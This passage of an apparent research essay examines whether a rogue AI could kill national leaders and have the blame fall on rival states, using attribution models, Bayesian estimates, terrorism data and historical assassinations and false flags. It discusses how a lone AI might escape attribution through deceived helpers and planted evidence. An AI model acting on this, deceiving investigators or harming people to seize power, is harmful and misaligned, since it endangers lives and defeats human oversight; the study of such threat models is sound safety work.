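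In the model, an attacker strikes when its gain exceeds the added risk of retaliation from attacking. A rogue AI would be an extreme case of a hidden attacker. If the defender does not suspect the AI, attacking adds no risk of retaliation, so any gain is enough. The model does not include such an attacker, since the defender knows all n suspects from the start.

Baliga and colleagues also show that better attribution can weaken deterrence. In their example, the United States faces one possible attacker, North Korea. An attack produces a signal pointing to North Korean servers three times out of four, but the same signal appears one time in four when nobody has attacked. The United States retaliates only if it is at least 50% sure. In equilibrium, North Korea attacks in a quarter of its opportunities, which is just often enough to make the United States 50% sure when it sees the signal.

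Suppose that American analysts discover a snippet of code that only North Koreans use, and can find it in a quarter of attacks. When they find it, they are certain that North Korea attacked. But when they see the servers without the snippet, they have more reason to suspect a false alarm and are less willing to retaliate. North Korea takes advantage of this and now attacks in a third of its opportunities. Some other improvements always strengthen deterrence, including fewer false alarms. Deterrence also improves when the defender fails to detect an attack that it would otherwise have detected but not attributed confidently enough to retaliate.

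The perverse result matters less after a decapitation strike than before one, because it works by encouraging attacks. Once an attack has happened, extra information can only make retaliation more accurate. The reasoning about the snippet could even protect an innocent rival. If investigators know the habits of the rival's intelligence service and expect traces of them in half of its operations, finding none halves the rival's likelihood. In the one-capital example, the rival's posterior probability would fall from 0.90 to 0.81 and the AI's would rise to 0.09. This change is modest, but several missing traces of different kinds would together produce a larger one.

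### How often investigators find the culprit

The best statistical evidence against the decapitation argument comes from research on a different fear, that a state might secretly give a nuclear weapon to terrorists and escape blame. In *The Sham of All Fears*, Lieber and Press (2013) tested whether anyone could expect to stay anonymous after such an attack. Because there have been no nuclear terrorist attacks, they studied conventional ones. Their data covered more than 18,000 attacks worldwide between 1998 and 2008, according to the Wilson Quarterly's *Who's Afraid of Nuclear Terrorism?*

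The deadlier the attack, the more often somebody identified the perpetrators. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Study Downplays Threat of “Nuclear Handoff,” But Nuclear Terrorism Threat Remains* (2013) gives a rate of 40% for attacks that killed no more than four people and 73% for those that killed more than 100. For attacks that killed at least ten people on the soil of the United States or a major ally, the rate was 97% (36 of 37). According to Lieber and Press, this is because powerful countries that suffer a terrible attack spend enormous sums, pressure other governments and sometimes do unspeakable things to find out who was responsible. Press adds that the United States had firmly attributed the attacks of 11 September 2001 to al-Qaeda well before al-Qaeda claimed them.

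The murder of a president would fall in the 40% group if judged only by its death toll. But it would provoke as much effort as the attacks in the 97% group, so if effort is what produces results, 97% is the better guide.

However, the figures measure how often someone was identified as the perpetrator, not how often the identification was right. If investigators blame the wrong group and never discover the mistake, the attack is counted as a success, so the attribution rate could be very high even if every identification were wrong. Lieber and Press have good reasons to think that most of the identifications are correct, since many of them rest on intercepts and arrests. But their data are about whether an attacker can stay anonymous, and the decapitation argument depends only on the survivors blaming somebody else.

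The rates also seem unlikely to apply to a rogue AI. The methods that Lieber and Press credit depend on the attacker being an organisation of people. Its members telephone each other, boast, quarrel, get arrested and sell information, and allied governments pass on tips from their own informants. An AI working alone has no members to arrest and no relatives or associates who might go to the police. If it hired or deceived human helpers, they could be caught and questioned, which would make the usual methods somewhat effective again, though the helpers might believe they had been working for a foreign government.

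The second half of Lieber and Press's argument fits a rogue AI even less well. They reason that investigators who have identified a terrorist group can easily find the state behind it, because few states sponsor terrorism, most groups have only one or two sponsors, and a state would trust a nuclear weapon only to a group it had known for years. A rogue AI has no sponsor, but investigators who expected to find one might follow this reasoning to the country where the AI's developers work, and so blame the rival after all. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation makes a related objection about nuclear terrorism. It accepts that states are unlikely to give terrorists nuclear weapons, but thinks that terrorists are more likely to steal the material and build a bomb themselves, in which case no government would have authorised the attack.

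If investigators nearly always find human culprits in the end, a long failure to find any is evidence that the culprit is not human. Suppose that the chance of the culprit still being unidentified a year after the president's death is 3% if other humans did it, 10% if a rival state did, since it can hide better, and 95% if an AI did. Applying Bayes' rule again to the posteriors in the table gives 0.66 for the rival, 0.01 for other humans and 0.33 for the AI. The AI would become a serious suspect even though nobody had found any trace of it, but only if the government waited the year and investigators had included an AI among the suspects from the start. If they had not included it, the same year of failure would leave them 98% sure of the rival.

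### Anger and the appearance of design

Bayes' rule describes how people should reason, but frightened officials may not follow it. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) that decision-makers tend to see other states as more centralised, disciplined and deliberate than they are. They know how muddled their own government is, but they read a rival's accidents, internal quarrels and unauthorised acts as parts of a plan. Jervis thought decision-makers also overestimate how much other states have them in mind when acting.

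After a president's murder, the tendency Jervis describes, to see a plan behind other states' actions, would lead analysts to treat coincidences as evidence. If the rival's ambassador had flown home that week, or its submarines had left port early, they would be inclined to see preparation. They would also be slow to accept that some faction or contractor in the rival country had acted without orders. But Jervis's point doesn't fully apply, because his examples are mostly of people who see a plan where there was none, and in the decapitation scenario there is one. The survivors would be right to see a plan but would mistakenly assume that only a government could have made it.

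Pischedda and colleagues tested whether anger affects blame. They asked 402 American adults to read about a fictional terrorist attack that had caused hundreds of casualties. In the story, intelligence agencies and the media considered an invented group called the Sons of Freedom the probable culprit. Half the participants read that the attack had hit their own country, and the other half that it had hit a foreign one. Within each half, some read that the group had claimed the attack and others that it had not.

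When nobody had claimed the attack, 51% of people who read about an attack on their own country were at least somewhat confident that the Sons of Freedom had done it, compared with 34% of those who read about an attack on a foreign country. When the group had claimed the attack, it made no significant difference whose country was the victim. People whose own country was attacked were also more likely to name anger as their main feeling (33% versus 20%), and anger accounted for about a quarter of the difference in confident blame. Pischedda and colleagues explain that anger makes people feel certain, want someone to blame, and dismiss evidence that doesn't fit.

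The experiment is only a limited test of the decapitation argument. The participants were ordinary members of the public, few of whom can have felt much about an invented attack. Because the researchers supplied the suspect, the results show that victims are quicker to be sure about a suspect they are given, but not which suspect they would choose themselves. Fear, which psychologists associate with uncertainty and more careful thinking, was also more common among the victims. Successors who expected to be killed next might be at least as afraid as they were angry.

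Bystander governments normally act as a check on a victim's accusations. After a wave of cyberattacks on Estonia in 2007, its leaders accused Russia while officials from other NATO countries held back. When the United States blamed Iran for attacks on oil tankers in the Gulf of Oman in 2019, Japan and Germany said the evidence was insufficient. After a worldwide decapitation strike, many of the governments that would usually urge patience would have lost their own leaders, so there would be fewer calm outsiders to ask for proof.

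### Whether to accuse, and on what proof

A government that thinks it knows the culprit may still prefer to say nothing. Edwards and colleagues study that choice in a model they call the blame game. An attacker is either vulnerable, meaning that the victim can hurt it by blaming it, or not vulnerable. Blaming a vulnerable attacker gains the victim g. Blaming one that is not vulnerable costs the victim C, because the victim looks weak or provokes a further attack. Staying silent costs n, mainly through public anger at the government's inaction. A victim that does not know which type it faces, and thinks the attacker is vulnerable with probability v, does better to blame when

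vg − (1 − v)C > −n

which rearranges to

v > (C − n) / (g + C)

Suppose g is 2, C is 10 and n is 1. The victim should then speak up only if it is more than 75% sure that the attacker is vulnerable. If public anger raises n to 7, the threshold drops to 25%. Few events would increase the harm of staying silent as much as the murder of a head of government, so on this model a new leader might accuse a rival even while doubting that the accusation would do any good.

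The model also explains why some victims keep quiet. When Israel destroyed a nuclear facility that Syria was building, Syria did not immediately admit the attack had happened, let alone blame Israel. Edwards and colleagues suggest that Syria knew who was responsible but could not hurt Israel, and would have looked weaker for making an accusation it could not back up.

In the basic game, the victim never blames an innocent party. Edwards and colleagues extend the game to ask when a third party, or an accident, can break a peace between two states. The victim must believe that the other state attacked it, and the conditions for blaming must hold. The accused state then becomes a victim too, and must find it worthwhile to attack in response. A third party that hits only one state needs that state to blame the other and the other to attack in response. After a decapitation strike in both capitals,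 both governments would already be victims and could be preparing accusations at the same time.

Edwards and colleagues are more encouraging about attribution than Baliga and colleagues, at least when both sides have it. They find that a state that cannot tell who is attacking it, and doubts it could hurt the attacker, is likely to be attacked and might strike first because it has little to lose. Two states that can both trace attacks well are less likely to fight than a pair in which only one can.

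International law sets a higher standard than either model. A state that uses force in self-defence must show that the state it struck was responsible for an armed attack on it. The International Court of Justice applied this rule in its 2003 *Oil Platforms* judgment, in Iran's case against the United States. In October 1987 a missile hit the *Sea Isle City*, a Kuwaiti tanker sailing under the American flag, and in April 1988 a mine damaged the frigate USS *Samuel B. Roberts*. The United States blamed Iran both times and attacked Iranian oil platforms in response. The Court held that the United States had to prove Iran's responsibility and had not done so for the missile. For the mine, American forces had found other mines in the same area with serial numbers that matched Iranian stock. The Court called this evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive", and rejected the American plea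 of self-defence. It also denied Iran compensation, because the attacks had not infringed the freedom of commerce protected by a treaty between the two countries.

The 90% probability that the rival did it in the one-capital example would fall well short of this standard. Most of it comes from the rival's reputation, and the rest from the killer's skill and silence. None of this evidence is as specific as a serial number. A government that cared about its legal position, or needed allies who did, would have to wait for the slow investigation. But the United States attacked the platforms three days after the missile and again four days after the mine, and the Court ruled against it 15 years later.

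## Leaders whose deaths were blamed on the wrong party or never explained

Proof of who killed a national leader has often taken about as long to arrive as the *Oil Platforms* judgment did, or has never arrived. Five well-known cases test step 3 of the decapitation argument, the claim that survivors suspect their existing rivals. They also bear on step 4, because mass killing followed the accusation in two of the five.

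### Sarajevo, 1914

On 28 June 1914 Gavrilo Princip, a nineteen-year-old Bosnian Serb, shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the throne of Austria-Hungary. Police seized Princip on the spot and soon caught most of the other plotters, so the only open question was who had sent them. On 29 June, Serbia's envoy in Vienna telegraphed that the press there was already saying the plot had been prepared in Belgrade, the Serbian capital (*The Serbian Blue Book*, 1914, World War I Document Archive).

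On 30 June the Austro-Hungarian foreign minister, Leopold Berchtold, told the German ambassador that every indication pointed the same way. According to the ambassador's telegram, reproduced in *Kaiser Wilhelm on Austria's Ultimatum, July 1914*, Berchtold also thought somebody clever had picked the assassins for their age, because they were too young to receive the heaviest sentences. A more ordinary explanation is that violent nationalist groups tend to attract teenagers. Jervis described this habit of treating an accident as part of a rival's plan.

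Williamson (1993) writes in *Confrontation with Serbia* that the police in Sarajevo traced the conspiracy back to Serbia but found no "unambiguous" evidence against the authorities there. On 10 July the foreign office sent a lawyer, Friedrich von Wiesner, to re-examine the material. Three days later Wiesner telegraphed that nothing proved the Serbian government's complicity in the murder, or even gave grounds to suppose it.

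Many people have quoted that sentence to show that Austria-Hungary knew its accusation was baseless and attacked anyway. Rauchensteiner (2014), in *The First World War*, objects that the sentence comes from the end of the telegram's first part, and that the new Yugoslav government circulated a shortened version after the war. In the second part, Wiesner wrote that the plotters had decided on the murder in Belgrade, that Serbian state officials had helped them prepare it, and that the bombs came from a Serbian army depot. Rauchensteiner adds that the head of Serbian military intelligence, Dragutin Dimitrijević, the prime minister and some other ministers knew about the plot beforehand, but that the government as a whole did not know of it or order it. Historians still argue over how much the prime minister knew.

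Vienna was therefore right that the plot came from Serbia and partly right about which officials were involved, but wrong to treat the murder as an act of the Serbian government. Some of the facts emerged in 1917, when a Serbian military court tried Dimitrijević, and historians took decades to establish the rest.

By then it no longer mattered whether Belgrade was behind the murder, and it might not have mattered in July 1914 either. Williamson finds that Emperor Franz Joseph, Berchtold and the rest of the ruling elite, except the Hungarian prime minister, decided almost from the start that they had to consider military action against Serbia. Germany promised its support about a week before Wiesner reported. On 7 July the Serbian envoy wrote that influential circles in Vienna meant to settle the Serbian question whether or not anyone proved Belgrade's involvement. His letter, in the World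 War I Document Archive, is weak evidence by itself because it comes from a collection that Serbia published in its own defence, but it agrees with Williamson's chronology. On 23 July Austria-Hungary sent Serbia an ultimatum that Austro-Hungarian diplomats had written to be unacceptable, and declared war five days later.

Williamson also notes that Vienna already had substantial information about the Black Hand, the secret society that Dimitrijević led, but failed to use it. That allowed Belgrade to sidestep some of the ultimatum's demands. The failure may have been due to disorganization, but Vienna would probably have searched its files harder if its decision had depended on the proof.

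Franz Ferdinand had opposed a war with Serbia, while the chief of the general staff had been asking for one for years. The murder gave those who wanted war a reason for it and removed one of their most powerful opponents. A worldwide decapitation strike would change the balance between cautious and warlike officials in every capital it hit, whoever was blamed, and nobody could predict in which directions.

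### The Rwandan president's aircraft, 1994

On the evening of 6 April 1994, a missile brought down a jet as it came in to land at Kigali, the capital of Rwanda. The attack killed President Juvénal Habyarimana of Rwanda, President Cyprien Ntaryamira of Burundi and the Rwandan army's chief of staff. A peace agreement had paused a civil war between Habyarimana's government, which drew its support from the Hutu majority, and the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), a mainly Tutsi rebel movement.

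The accusation came within hours, before anyone had examined the wreck. Melvern (2008) recounts that the extremist Hutu radio station RTLM announced that "Tutsi rebels" had killed President Habyarimana and that Belgian peacekeepers had helped them. Human Rights Watch reports that army officers spread the rumour about the Belgians, and that Habyarimana's supporters never produced proof of it. The next day, soldiers who believed the rumour killed ten Belgian peacekeepers.

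The Presidential Guard began killing Tutsi and other civilians shortly after the crash. Over the next three months, Hutu extremists killed about three quarters of Rwanda's Tutsi. Human Rights Watch concludes that the organisers used the president's death as a pretext for a slaughter they had planned for months. Their first moves support this, because they targeted the moderate leaders who might have stopped them. Within an hour of the crash, soldiers had blockaded the home of the prime minister, Agathe Uwilingiyimana, who led what remained of the civilian government. Colonel Théoneste Bagosora took charge of the meeting of senior officers that night and refused to let the army work with her. Soldiers murdered her the next day.

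Who fired the missile is still disputed after more than thirty years. In 2006 a French judge issued arrest warrants for nine RPF officers. A Rwandan commission then blamed Hutu extremists, but Reyntjens's *The RPF did it* (2020) points out that all its members belonged to the RPF. In 2012 experts working for two other French judges concluded that the missile had come from an area held by the Rwandan army. JURIST's *France report clears Rwanda president of assassination charge* (2012) says this appeared to clear the RPF's leader, Paul Kagame, who was by then president of Rwanda.

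Much of the argument is about where the missile was fired. The French experts favoured Kanombe, a military domain that the rebels could hardly have entered. Most eyewitnesses had pointed to a farm in the Masaka valley, a few kilometres away. African Arguments' *Rwanda* defends the experts with a calculation. A group of Belgian military doctors near the Kanombe site heard the launch before they saw the explosion. The farm was more than 2.7 km from their house, so the sound of a launch there, travelling at 343 metres per second, would have taken almost eight seconds to reach them. A missile from the farm would have hit the aircraft after about six and a half seconds, so the doctors would have seen the explosion before they heard the launch.

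Reyntjens cites two of the same doctors as evidence for the other side. A week after the attack, one of them told Belgian investigators that he had seen a projectile rising in the east, the direction of the Masaka valley, and the other agreed. Reyntjens also cites two missile launchers that displaced civilians reported finding in the valley. Their serial numbers fit a batch the Soviet Union sold to Uganda, which supplied the RPF. The launchers have since disappeared. The timing argument is the more precise of the two, but it depends on people correctly remembering the order of two events a few seconds apart. In 2022 France's highest court ended the case, finding insufficient charges against anyone, Courthouse News reported.

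Learning on the first night who fired the missile would probably not have saved many lives, because the people directing the massacres controlled the radio and the best troops. Some of them may already have known, since soldiers spent a day and a half killing the inhabitants of Masaka hill, and Human Rights Watch suggests that they were eliminating witnesses.

Burundi's president, Ntaryamira, died in the same crash. His country had the same division between Hutu and Tutsi as Rwanda, and had suffered its own massacres six months earlier. That night the speaker of Burundi's parliament, next in line for the presidency, went on television with the defence minister and the army's chief of staff to appeal for calm. No genocide followed in Burundi. The attack gave both governments an occasion for revenge, but only Rwanda's, whose soldiers had already prepared a massacre, took it. The comparison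 is imperfect because few people thought the attackers were aiming at Ntaryamira, and Burundi's own civil war continued for years.

### Kennedy, 1963

Police in Dallas arrested Lee Harvey Oswald less than an hour and a half after the shooting of President John F. Kennedy on 22 November 1963. Oswald had lived in the Soviet Union for more than two years and had recently visited the Soviet and Cuban missions in Mexico City. This history immediately led people to suspect Moscow and Havana, although it was little evidence of who, if anyone, had sent him.

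The CIA then could not locate the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, for a day or two. It feared that he was in a secret command centre, either bracing for American retaliation or preparing to attack, according to an internal agency history summarised by Richelson (2013) in *Studies in Intelligence*. An innocent leader who expects to be blamed has as much reason to seek shelter as a guilty one, so the CIA could infer almost nothing from Khrushchev's absence. After a worldwide decapitation strike, every surviving leader would go into hiding on the first day, and every rival would have the same grounds for alarm.

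Within days, a Nicaraguan informant, Gilberto Alvarado, made the more specific allegation that he had seen Oswald take money in the Cuban embassy in Mexico City. Alvarado soon admitted inventing the story, then retracted the admission and did badly on a lie-detector test. In their notes to the telephone call *Lyndon Johnson and Richard Russell on 29 November 1963*, Holland, Shreve and colleagues suggest that Johnson, the new president, had this allegation in mind when he told Senator Russell that there were things he couldn't discuss. Johnson wanted a single commission to examine the evidence because House and Senate committees were planning separate investigations that might conflict.

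Johnson rang Russell again that evening to tell him he was on the commission. In this call, which Holland and colleagues published as *Lyndon Johnson and Richard Russell (President Johnson joined by Albert Moursund)*, Johnson said that accusations against Khrushchev and Fidel Castro could lead to a war that would kill 40 million Americans in an hour. He had used the same argument on Chief Justice Earl Warren, who had at first refused to lead the commission. By Johnson's account, Warren began to cry and agreed to serve after Johnson described a report about an incident in Mexico City. Johnson told Russell that Khrushchev had nothing to do with the murder. Russell agreed about Khrushchev but said he wouldn't be surprised if Castro had been involved.

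It is hard to know how frightened Johnson was. He was known as a forceful persuader and needed two reluctant men to agree, so he may have made the danger sound more immediate than he thought it was. But he did cite the risk of war as a reason to have a slow official inquiry handle the accusation instead of politicians, whereas the Austro-Hungarian government in 1914 had used an accusation to justify a war.

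His officials also wanted a particular answer. On 25 November Nicholas Katzenbach, the deputy attorney general, wrote to one of Johnson's aides, in *Memorandum for Mr. Moyers* (1963), that the public had to be satisfied that Oswald was the assassin and had no confederates still at large. He wanted to cut off speculation about Oswald's motive and to have some basis for rebutting talk of a Communist conspiracy. The Mary Ferrell Foundation's *Katzenbach Memo*, whose commentary is suspicious of the official account, fairly objects that nobody could have known these things three days after the murder. The CIA's director, John McCone, also withheld "incendiary" information about the agency's activities from the commission, which a CIA historian later called a "benign cover up", according to UPI (2015). The best-known secret was that the CIA had been plotting to kill Castro, which would have given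 him a motive to have Kennedy killed.

The Warren Commission reported in September 1964, ten months after Kennedy's murder, that Oswald had acted alone and that it had found no evidence of a foreign conspiracy. No war followed, although most Americans have told pollsters ever since that they believe in some kind of conspiracy.

This case counts against step 4 of the decapitation argument, because the successor had a suspect with links to the country's main enemy and chose to calm people down. But an inquiry meant to reassure the public is also likely to settle for the least dangerous explanation available. If an AI had been responsible, officials who thought like Katzenbach might have blamed a lone extremist and set aside whatever did not fit. That would prevent a war with a rival but leave the AI undiscovered.

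### Hariri, 2005

A suicide bomber killed Rafik Hariri and 21 other people in Beirut on 14 February 2005, four months after Hariri resigned as Lebanon's prime minister. His supporters immediately blamed Syria, which had kept troops in Lebanon for almost three decades and had quarrelled bitterly with Hariri over its control of Lebanese politics. Arab News' *Khaddam recounts final Damascus meeting* (2026) describes a summer 2004 meeting at which, according to a former Syrian vice president, President Bashar al-Assad told Hariri he would break the bones of anyone who defied him.

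According to Rappler, prosecutors said two of the plotters had tried to divert suspicion by sending Al Jazeera a false video in which an invented group claimed responsibility. The video did little to protect Syria. The Lebanese opposition already suspected Syria, which had a strong motive, and was unlikely to be swayed by a claim from an unknown group. This suggests that planted evidence works best when it points towards an enemy the victims already fear.

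The accusation fuelled mass protests and foreign pressure that forced Syria to withdraw its troops by the end of April. Five months before the bombing, France and the United States had sponsored a UN resolution calling for foreign forces to leave Lebanon, so the killing helped Syria's opponents get something they already wanted. Vienna had used the Sarajevo murder in a similar way, but here the aim was a withdrawal, which Syria could carry out without a fight. Lebanon was also far too weak to attack Syria.

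The evidence soon began to weaken. In November 2005 Hosam Taher Hosam, a Syrian witness in the UN inquiry, said that his testimony against Syrian and Lebanese officials was false and that Hariri's son Saad had bribed him to give it. JURIST's *Chief witness in Hariri probe says story false, was bribed* (2005) reports that a spokesman for the family called this baseless. Four Lebanese generals spent nearly four years in prison before a judge freed them for lack of evidence.

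In 2010 Saad Hariri, by then prime minister, retracted the charge. Daily News Egypt's *Lebanon PM says he erred in blaming father's murder on Syria* quotes him calling it a "political accusation" that his side had made prematurely, and he told Asharq Al-Awsat that false witnesses had misled the investigation. His retraction is not much better evidence than the accusation, because he governed in a coalition with Hezbollah, the armed Lebanese movement allied with Syria, and was trying to repair relations with Damascus.

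The Special Tribunal for Lebanon, an international court, relied largely on mobile phone records. In August 2020, fifteen years after the bombing, it convicted Salim Ayyash, a member of Hezbollah. It convicted two more men on appeal in 2022, and UN News' *Justice served* (2023) reported that all three were still at large. The judges found no evidence that Hezbollah's leaders were involved and no direct evidence against Syria (UN News, 2020). But when they sentenced Ayyash, they said that the attack "most probably" involved state actors, and they considered Syria the most likely state (JURIST, *Special Tribunal for Lebanon sentences Hezbollah member to five life terms*, 2020).

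So nobody has shown that the first accusation was wrong. The tribunal reasoned from the group to its likely sponsor, the step that Lieber and Press expected investigators to find easy. After hearing from 297 witnesses, the judges suspected one state but could not prove that it had ordered the killing. New allegations are still appearing. In *Siniora* (Charbel 2026), the former prime minister Fouad Siniora says Hariri once told him that he had uncovered Hezbollah plots against his own life.

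### Smolensk, 2010

On 10 April 2010 a Polish air force jet crashed in fog near Smolensk in western Russia, killing all 96 people on board. The dead included President Lech Kaczyński, the governor of the central bank, the chief of the general staff and the commanders of the army, navy and air force. They were on their way to Katyn to mark the seventieth anniversary of the Soviet secret police's massacre of Polish officers, the best-known Soviet crime against Poland. The accident looked much like an attack because it killed a NATO member's president and most of its senior commanders at once, on the territory of a former oppressor, as they travelled to commemorate that crime.

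The Polish and Russian governments nevertheless treated the crash as an accident from the start. Prime Minister Donald Tusk, who had not been on the flight, met Vladimir Putin at the crash site that evening. The speaker of the Polish parliament became acting president the same day, and deputies took over the military commands. Within two months the Polish government had published a transcript of the cockpit recording. In January 2011 Russian-led investigators blamed the crew for descending too low in the fog. In July a Polish government commission agreed that the crew had descended too low, but it also blamed poor training and misleading information from the Russian air traffic controllers.

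In this case the false accusation grew after investigators had published the correct explanation. Kaczyński's twin brother, Jarosław, who led the Law and Justice party, eventually said openly that Lech had been murdered. Russia's refusal to return the wreckage made suspicion easier to sustain. After the party took power in 2015, its defence minister set up a new inquiry, which claimed that explosions had destroyed the aircraft. The government that took over in 2023 closed the inquiry and rejected its work. In polls, very roughly a quarter to a third of Poles have said they believe there was an attack.

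The politicians who governed the country for eight years thought or said that Russia had murdered their president. They had a large army and powerful allies, but they did not use force against Russia or try to persuade NATO to do so. Members of a government can evidently believe for years that a rival killed their head of state without going to war, at least when the rival has nuclear weapons.

### What separates the cases that escalated

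The table sets out the conditions that seem most likely to explain why some of these accusations led to mass killing.

| Case | Earlier wish for war | Strength of the accused | How leaders treated suspicion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarajevo | Strong in Vienna | Weak, with a strong ally | Encouraged it | World war |
| Rwanda | Strong among Hutu extremists | Strong rebels, defenceless civilians | Encouraged it | Genocide and civil war |
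| Kennedy | None against Moscow, some against Havana | Soviet Union strong, Cuba weak | Discouraged it | No war |
| Hariri | None | Much stronger than the accuser | Encouraged it, later withdrew it | Syrian withdrawal |
| Smolensk | None | Much stronger than the accuser | Discouraged it, later encouraged it | No war |

An existing wish for war best explains which cases escalated. In both that did, the people in charge had wanted to fight before anybody died, and they needed an accusation that their followers would accept, whether or not it was accurate. The two accusations that the evidence now contradicts most clearly, against Moscow in 1963 and again in 2010, led to no fighting. The nearest thing to a deadly honest mistake is the killing of the ten Belgian peacekeepers by soldiers who believed a rumour that officers had spread. The plain version of the decapitation argument requires a government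 to go to war because it sincerely misjudged who had killed its leader, and that happened in none of the five cases.

Cuba doesn't fit this explanation well. The United States had sponsored an invasion in 1961 and was still trying to get rid of Castro. Cuba was weak, and Kennedy's killer had visited its consulate eight weeks before the assassination. If hostility and a convenient suspect were enough, the United States should have attacked Cuba in 1963. Johnson's restraint may have prevented an attack, or he may have had no choice, because attacking risked a nuclear war with Cuba's protector, the Soviet Union. The strength of the accused also matters in Lebanon and Poland, where leaders encouraged suspicion for years but no war followed. Still, a powerful protector doesn't always deter an attack, since Austria-Hungary attacked Serbia although it knew that Russia might intervene.

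Releasing evidence early reduces the danger if the evidence clears the rival. Poland published the cockpit transcript quickly, and the Dallas police had their suspect the same afternoon, which probably helped. The Austrian police also had suspects and confessions within days, but these led towards Belgrade. After a silent attack by an AI, investigators would have little to publish that cleared the rival, apart from the absence of any trace of its involvement.

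These conditions also tend to occur together, since governments mostly want wars they expect to win, and leaders who fear a strong enemy have good reason to discourage suspicion. Five cases are too few to separate their effects, but they suggest that a decapitation strike would be most dangerous where some faction already wanted a war, and that nuclear-armed rivals with no such faction would probably behave more like Johnson than Berchtold.

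This reassurance weakens as the number of capitals hit grows. Suppose that each successor government had a 10% chance of being led by someone who wanted a war and was ready to use the deaths to start it. If a strike hit twelve capitals and the chances were independent, the probability of at least one such government would be 1 − 0.9^12, or about 72%. The 10% is invented, and most of these governments could not start a war that would divide the great powers. But restraint in Washington and Beijing might not be enough if, for example, the new rulers of a smaller nuclear state were less restrained.

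### A biased sample

Famous cases are a poor guide to how often wrong or unproven blame leads to war. Sarajevo is famous because a world war followed it. If Austria-Hungary had accepted an apology, few people outside the region would now know Princip's name. The other four cases are famous partly because of long arguments about who was responsible. Historians and journalists write less about a death when investigators explain it within a week and everyone accepts the explanation, so lists of famous cases exaggerate both how often these deaths lead to war and how often they remain unsolved.

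An air crash in 1988 killed Pakistan's president, Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq, several of his senior generals and the American ambassador. Investigators never agreed on whether it was sabotage, and Pakistan did not go to war over it, although it had many enemies to suspect. In May 2024 a helicopter crash killed Iran's president and foreign minister, a month after Iran and Israel had attacked each other directly for the first time. Iran's armed forces announced within days that they had found no sign of an attack, and their final report attributed the crash to the weather.

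Cases in which nobody discovered the mistake are also missing, because they are counted as solved, as in Lieber and Press's data. These omissions skew the results in opposite directions, and only a count of leaders' deaths that included the obscure ones could show how often war follows. Even that count would not cover the situation that matters most to the argument, since the accused state did not lose its own leader on the same day in any of these cases.

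## False flags and other attacks wrongly pinned on a state

The plotters who sent Al Jazeera a false video after Hariri's murder hoped to shift the blame to an invented group. Governments have staged whole attacks so that another state would take the blame. The most famous of these false flags came just before wars, but they are poor evidence that the survivors of a decapitation strike would fight the wrong enemy. A government that fakes an attack on itself as a pretext for war knows who did it, and only needs its own public, or a few neutral states, to believe the story. A third party that wants two other states to fall out has to fool the people who decide what those states do. The decapitation argument also requires decision-makers to be wrong about who attacked, and there are far fewer historical examples of that.

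### Attacks staged as pretexts

On the night of 18 September 1931, Japanese officers set off a small explosion beside a Japanese-owned railway near Mukden (now Shenyang), in Manchuria, and blamed Chinese soldiers. The officers belonged to the Kwantung Army, which guarded the railway. The blast did so little damage that a train passed the spot soon afterwards and arrived on time. By the next day the army had occupied the city, and within about five months it held most of Manchuria.

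The officers had no orders from Tokyo, so they had to win over their own government as well as the Japanese public. The public believed them. The government had good reason not to, because Japan's consul-general in Mukden cabled the foreign minister the next day that the army had probably planned the whole affair. The cabinet was not fooled for long and tried to limit the fighting, but it could not control the army and eventually accepted the conquest.

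Foreign governments were sceptical too. A League of Nations commission led by the British peer Lord Lytton reported in October 1932 that the Japanese operations that night were not legitimate self-defence, though it accepted that officers on the spot might have thought they were. Japan then left the League. Proof of the plot came out at the Tokyo war crimes trials after 1945, and one of the conspirators described the plot in print in 1956.

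The Soviet Union used a similar story against Finland. On 26 November 1939 it announced that Finnish artillery had shelled the Soviet border village of Mainila and killed four soldiers. Finland replied that its guns were too far back to reach the village, and offered a joint inquiry. The Soviet Union instead renounced the two countries' non-aggression treaty and invaded on 30 November. The accusation gave the Soviet public a reason for the war but convinced few foreign governments. The League of Nations expelled the Soviet Union in December. After the Soviet collapse, a Russian historian searched the daily reports of Red Army units in the area and found no record of the deaths.

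Germany had staged its own incident three months earlier. On the evening of 31 August 1939, SS men posing as Polish insurgents seized a German radio station at Gleiwitz, near the Polish border, and broadcast a short message in Polish. They left behind the body of Franciszek Honiok, a local man with Polish sympathies whom the SS had arrested the day before. The SS staged several other incidents along the border around the same time. German troops invaded Poland the next morning.

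Hitler had told his generals on 22 August that he would supply a propaganda reason for the war, whether or not it was plausible. He wanted to persuade Germans that Poland had started the war and to give Britain and France an excuse to stay out, but both countries declared war on 3 September. Alfred Naujocks, who led the raid on the radio station, described it in a 1945 affidavit for the Nuremberg trials.

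In March 1962 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff proposed pretexts for invading Cuba, under the code name Northwoods. Their memorandum suggested blowing up an American ship at Guantánamo Bay, faking the destruction of a civilian airliner and staging a terrorist campaign in Florida, and blaming Cuba for all of it. The plan was meant to deceive the public in the United States and abroad. President Kennedy's administration rejected the proposals, and the public learned of them only when the government declassified the memorandum in 1997.

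Kennedy's murder gave Johnson a ready excuse to attack Cuba only twenty months after the country's most senior officers had asked for one in the Northwoods memorandum, but he did not use it. Kennedy had since replaced the chairman who signed the memorandum, but the episode suggests that a faction with a ready pretext may fail if civilian leaders refuse to go along, and a decapitation strike would kill many of those leaders.

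People who had already decided to fight invaded Manchuria, Finland and Poland on a pretext that hardly anyone abroad believed. A worldwide decapitation strike would give people like them a pretext they didn't have to stage.

### Deception by a third party

The Lavon affair of 1954 is a much closer match for the decapitation argument, because the deceiver was an outsider trying to change what other governments did. Britain was negotiating to withdraw its troops from the Suez Canal zone, and some Israeli officials feared that Egypt would become more dangerous once they left. Israeli military intelligence had recruited a small network of Egyptian Jews, and that July it used them to firebomb a post office and American libraries in Egypt, and planned to attack cinemas next. It hoped Britain and the United States would blame the Muslim Brotherhood, communists or other Egyptian malcontents and conclude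 that Egypt was too unstable for Britain to leave.

The deception lasted about three weeks. On 23 July a device caught fire early in an agent's pocket outside a cinema in Alexandria. The police arrested him and soon found the others. Britain and Egypt agreed the main terms of the withdrawal on 27 July, so the fires had evidently not changed British policy. Egypt hanged two members of the network in January 1955. Israel dismissed the charges as false at the time. Its prime minister, Moshe Sharett, had not known of the operation. The defence minister, Pinhas Lavon, resigned in February in a quarrel over who had given the order. Israel did not officially honour the surviving agents until 2005.

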